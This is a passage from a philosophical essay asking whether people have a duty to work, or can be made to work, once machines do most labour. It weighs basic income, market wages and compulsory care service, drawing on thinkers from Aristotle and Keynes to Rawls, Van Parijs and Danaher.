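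Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that any of this would last. They think limits on AI would need international agreement, because countries that adopted them to protect their citizens' influence could become poorer and weaker than countries that did not. English unions had an easier task when they won the right to quit in 1875, because employers still needed workers to run mines and mills.

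## Whether anyone has a duty to work when the work is not needed

If machines made human labour unnecessary, people would lose bargaining power, but governments would also lose their usual reason for pushing people into jobs, which is that somebody has to grow the food, nurse the sick and mend the roads.

### The defence from necessity

Aristotle, who defended slavery, gave an early version of this defence. In *Politics*, he describes a slave as a living tool, as a lookout is for a ship's pilot. He then imagines tools that work by themselves, like the moving tripods that the god Hephaestus made. If a shuttle could weave without a hand to guide it, he writes, "chief workmen would not want [need] servants, nor masters slaves".

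Aristotle's remark that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, taken alone, makes slavery depend on the state of technology. A shortage of machines explains why someone has to weave, but not why the weaver has to be someone else's property. Aristotle justified slavery by arguing that some people are slaves by nature and better off with a master, which self-weaving shuttles would not change. He also reported that some of his contemporaries thought slavery rested on force and was unjust.

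The economist John Maynard Keynes applied the idea to capitalism in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that a fifteen-hour week would then satisfy most people's ingrained urge to work. He thought that until then societies had to put up with greed and certain economic practices, "however distasteful and unjust they may be in themselves", because they helped to build up capital, and that afterwards people could drop them.

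Incomes in Britain and America have risen about as much as Keynes expected, but full-time employees still work well over thirty hours a week. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction of leisure badly wrong. Keynes himself saw part of the difficulty when he distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the desire to outdo the neighbours, which may have no limit. If that desire counts as a need, work will always be "necessary", and a duty to work can always be defended on that ground.

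The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1932) wrote in *In Praise of Idleness* that "the morality of work is the morality of slaves." He thought warriors and priests had taught peasants that hard work was a duty because this took less force than seizing their surplus. He gave the example of an invention that lets pin-makers produce pins twice as fast when the world already has enough. The pin-makers could all work four hours a day instead of eight, but in practice half of them lose their jobs and the rest work as long as before.

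Russell accepted a limited duty to work. Since work is mostly disagreeable, he thought it unjust to consume more than one produces. By this rule, someone whose yearly consumption takes 1,500 hours of human labour to produce owes about 1,500 hours of work a year. If machines cut that labour to 50 hours, the duty falls to about an hour a week.

John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that work is bad for most people most of the time and that societies should hasten its end. By work he means activity done for economic reward, which excludes housework and hobbies. He accepts that many people like their jobs. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that each person has good reason to take a job, but that together workers sustain a harmful system in which employers dominate staff, contracts become less secure, and careers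 take over people's free time. One of his examples is the insurer Aetna, which paid workers a bonus if they could prove they had slept enough.

In *The Case Against Work*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Danaher thinks robotics and AI weaken the objection that people have to work to survive, provided governments redistribute the gains. But the objection weakens only as machines take over the work, and in 2026 they have not taken over most of it. His argument is therefore a better reason to speed up automation than to think that nobody needs to work now.

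### Living off other people's work

Many people object to a basic income because it would let people who could contribute live off those who do. The philosopher John Rawls made this objection in a 1988 footnote, writing that people who surf all day off Malibu "must find a way to support themselves" without public funds (quoted in *Why surfers should not matter* (2023)).

Rawls counted leisure as a benefit. If the standard working day is eight hours, people who surf instead of working have eight more free hours than workers do, and he proposed to treat this extra leisure as equivalent to what the worst-off workers receive. But if machines shortened the standard day to two hours, surfers would have only two extra hours, and if nobody worked they would have none. By Rawls's reasoning, they would then have the same claim to public funds as everyone else.

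In a 1991 essay, Van Parijs replied to Rawls that surfers should be fed. He thinks everyone has an equal claim to the value of land and oil because nobody made them. Suppose ten people share an island whose land would rent for $1,000 a year. A surfer who leaves the farming to others gives up a tenth of the land, and can fairly ask for $100 from those who use it. Van Parijs extended the argument to inherited wealth and even to jobs, because when jobs are scarce, the people who hold them have something others want and cannot get.

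Van Donselaar thinks the surfer is still an exploiter. The surfer has no use for the land and profits only because a farmer wants it, while the farmer would be better off if the surfer did not exist. Allègre argues in *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?* that an equal share of natural resources gives people a right to use them but not to the proceeds when somebody else does, so the surfer may plant a field but may not collect rent from someone else who farms it.

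The political theorist Stuart White made the fullest case for reciprocity in *The Civic Minimum* (2003), arguing that citizens who share in what society produces should contribute in return, as long as its institutions are otherwise sufficiently just. He thought freeloaders treat workers as mere tools. According to Widerquist's *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, White conceded that a basic income funded from natural resources and past wealth largely escapes this objection, but said these assets were too small to fund an adequate one.

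Automation could make them large enough, because machines that ran for decades with little human help would themselves become inherited wealth. People who had recently built or paid for the machines would have a better claim to the income than their heirs would. An heir who lives on dividends does no more work than the surfer, so reciprocity gives no reason to prefer the heir.

White later softened his position in *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, concluding that the reply about inherited assets was powerful when combined with two others. The philosopher Andrew Lister offers a version of the objection that is harder to answer. In *Reconsidering the reciprocity objection to unconditional basic income*, he treats reciprocity as a limit on what people have to share. The surfer may owe nothing in return for sunshine, but others need not share with somebody who refuses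 to do their part. This objection still applies only if there is a part for the surfer to do.

Cholbi (2018), in *The Duty to Work*, accepts the principle of reciprocity but thinks it gives few workers today a duty to work. The duty applies only if a person's work does more good than harm, and only if it leaves them better off and able to meet their basic needs. Cholbi doubts that many jobs meet both conditions. He asks readers to imagine two strikes, one by marketing directors and compensation consultants, the other by teachers and subway operators, and expects the public to care only about the second.

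However, a strike mostly tests how soon people notice that someone has stopped working. Few would notice a bridge inspector's absence in the first month, for example. Few European workers say their work feels useless, so Cholbi probably underestimates how many workers contribute. But his first test would become decisive under full automation. If a machine keeps a firm's books better and more cheaply than an accountant, an accountant who insists on keeping them contributes nothing, and so cannot have a duty to keep them.

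Even where people have a duty to work when the work is not needed, it may not follow that anyone has the right to force them. In *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World*, Sticker (2025) argues that, on Kant's view, people ought to be useful to others but the state cannot enforce this. Someone who surfs instead of working could be selfish and still be entitled to eat.

### When nurses are needed and accountants are not

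The complaint about living off others is most serious if machines take over office work while nurses, cleaners and builders are still needed. *Should surfers be ostracized?* (Birnbaum 2011) discusses the problem that some people end up doing necessary tasks that most others dislike just as much. A nurse who lifts patients all night could reasonably resent a former accountant who spends the day at the beach.

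But the accountant may be unable to find a job. If Khosla's forecast is right, people would be left with enough work for about 36 full-time jobs for every 100 there are now. Most people would then be unable to fulfil a general duty to have a job. At most, they could have a duty to do a fair share of the remaining work, and a government could try to get that work done in several ways.

The state could keep benefits low, so that people still needed a wage. This would put a hundred people under pressure to fill 36 posts. The other 64 would suffer for no purpose, and competition from them would hold down the nurses' pay. Anyone with enough shares to live on would escape the pressure. Such a system seems unlikely to meet White's condition that institutions be sufficiently just.

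Alternatively, a government could pay everyone a basic income and let wages for the remaining work rise until enough people volunteered. Suppose a hospital needs three night cleaners, and the lowest wages that five possible candidates would accept are $15, $20, $25, $40 and $60 an hour. To fill all three jobs, it has to pay $25. If the same five people had nothing else to live on, they might all accept $12, and the hospital would save $13 an hour on each cleaner. Those who take the job at $25 could live as the surfers do but prefer to work at that wage, so they have much less to complain about.

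Patients or taxpayers would have to pay for the higher wages, though a tax on income from machines could raise the money without burdening the cleaners. The payment trials suggest that most people would keep working, so wages might not have to rise enormously. But nobody can train as a nurse within a month, however high the wage, and people who look after their own parents or children unpaid would not receive the higher wages.

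The remaining possibility is a duty to share care work. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, imagine a world in which machines do nearly everything except "affective" care, or meeting people's emotional needs. A robot might change a baby's nappy or drive an old man to the doctor, but they think it could not love the baby or really listen to the old man's stories. They expect women to end up doing most of this work while men enjoy their leisure. To prevent that, they suggest making everyone do a fair share, along the lines of the philosopher Elizabeth Brake's proposed Care Corps.

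They doubt that free time alone would solve the problem, citing Australian figures in which fathers who stay at home spend 19 hours a week on childcare and their employed partners spend 21. But in the same figures, when both parents have jobs, fathers spend 12 hours and mothers spend 23. Fathers at home therefore do seven hours more than fathers in two-job couples, so extra time may help a good deal without making the shares equal.

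How reasonable a shared service would be depends on how much work is left. If everyone who now works forty hours a week took an equal share of Khosla's remaining 36%, each would work 14.4 hours a week, close to Keynes's fifteen. Doing that work in one full-time block would take 14.4 years of a forty-year career, longer than most indentures. If only a twentieth of today's work still needed people, the block would last two years.

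Compulsory service would also bring back the legal bar on quitting that separates indenture from wage labour. American law allows such service on a small scale. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that required men to work on the roads for six days a year, send a substitute or pay $3, and ruled that this was not involuntary servitude. Until 2011, young German men who refused military service had to do civilian service instead, often in hospitals and care homes.

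Althorpe and Finneron-Burns accept that their scheme would involve coercion, but argue that it would coerce only people who wanted to live off others' care. They also concede that some patients might get carers with little talent or interest. This is a bigger problem than they acknowledge, because they rule out robots on the grounds that good care requires real feeling, and a law cannot make reluctant conscripts feel anything for their patients.

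Higher pay therefore looks like the fairest way to fill most of the remaining jobs, so long as a basic income lets people turn them down. A short period of compulsory service might be defensible for simple tasks that too few people would do even for higher pay. Economic pressure is the worst of the three options, because it burdens the most people and exempts the rich.

### Work as a good in itself

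Some people would count the end of work as a loss even if everyone kept their full pay. Deranty (2024), in *The case for work*, argues that the way employers organise work now is not a good reason to give up on it. If he is right, Danaher's complaints about bosses and insecure contracts are reasons to reform jobs rather than abolish them.

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns examine five benefits of work: income, skill, community, meaning and contributing to the lives of strangers. They think people could get the first four in other ways. A runner, for example, could still train for years and win races even if robots ran faster. Contribution is different because, although people could build houses as a game, anyone who needed a house would ask the robots for one.

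They doubt that this loss would matter much. They argue that people value contributing to society because everyone currently depends on everyone else's work, and that this ideal would lose its basis once that dependence ended. This seems to dismiss the loss too quickly. Parents whose children have grown up may be sad that nobody needs them to cook dinner any more, even though nothing has gone wrong and they would not want their children to be helpless. Similarly, a retired doctor could welcome machines that cured everyone and still have lost something.

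Danaher shares part of this worry, because machines good enough to end drudgery would probably also take over scientific discovery and much charitable work. He recommends that people turn to games, friendship and family, since a game can develop real skill even though winning it serves no larger purpose. By contrast, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that a basic income could create a "meaning vacuum", and proposes using the gains from AI to guarantee people socially valuable jobs instead. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) concludes that work helps adults keep their mental abilities and that retirement contributes to mental decline, but that volunteering can provide many of the same benefits as a job.

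If work is good for people, that is a much stronger reason to offer it to them, as the Marienthal job guarantee did, than to make them do it.

### Judging jobs that people once needed

A later generation with no need to work might decide that today's jobs were wrong all along, as most people now think slavery was. Russell believed that Athenian slave-owners used their leisure to make a lasting contribution to civilisation, but he did not think this made the system just.

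It might instead decide that employers and governments had wronged people but had an excuse. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the hiker, but the hiker still ought to pay for the furniture. Keynes similarly described practices that are unjust in themselves but useful. If the worst jobs of the 2020s were wrongs of this kind, the people who did them deserve some compensation, such as a decent pension for a miner with ruined lungs.

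A later society might also decide that wage labour had needed no excuse. Britain rationed food during the Second World War. Rationing butter would be oppressive in a country with plenty of it, but that does not make the officials of 1943 oppressors. If wage labour is like rationing, calling the jobs of 2026 servitude is a mistake.

Knowing that society needed the work is not enough to choose between these verdicts. Rationing was defensible partly because there was no gentler way to share out scarce food, and partly because it applied to rich and poor alike. Wage labour is harder to defend on both grounds, because governments could have made unemployment less frightening, and people who inherit enough money don't have to work.

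People often claim that a harsh practice is necessary, and abolishing it can show whether they were right. English employers insisted that they needed penal sanctions, but the mines and mills kept running after the sanctions were abolished. Automation would not provide such evidence about wage labour, because the need for work and the pressure to do it would disappear together. If nobody worked in 2080 and everyone ate well, that would not show that people in 2026 could have done without the pressure to work.

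The trials of unconditional payments are better evidence, because they took place while society still needed the work. They suggest, but cannot prove, that people would do much of today's work without the threat of poverty. The need for labour may therefore be a better excuse for the long hours of the 2020s than for leaving people without enough to live on if they refused a job.
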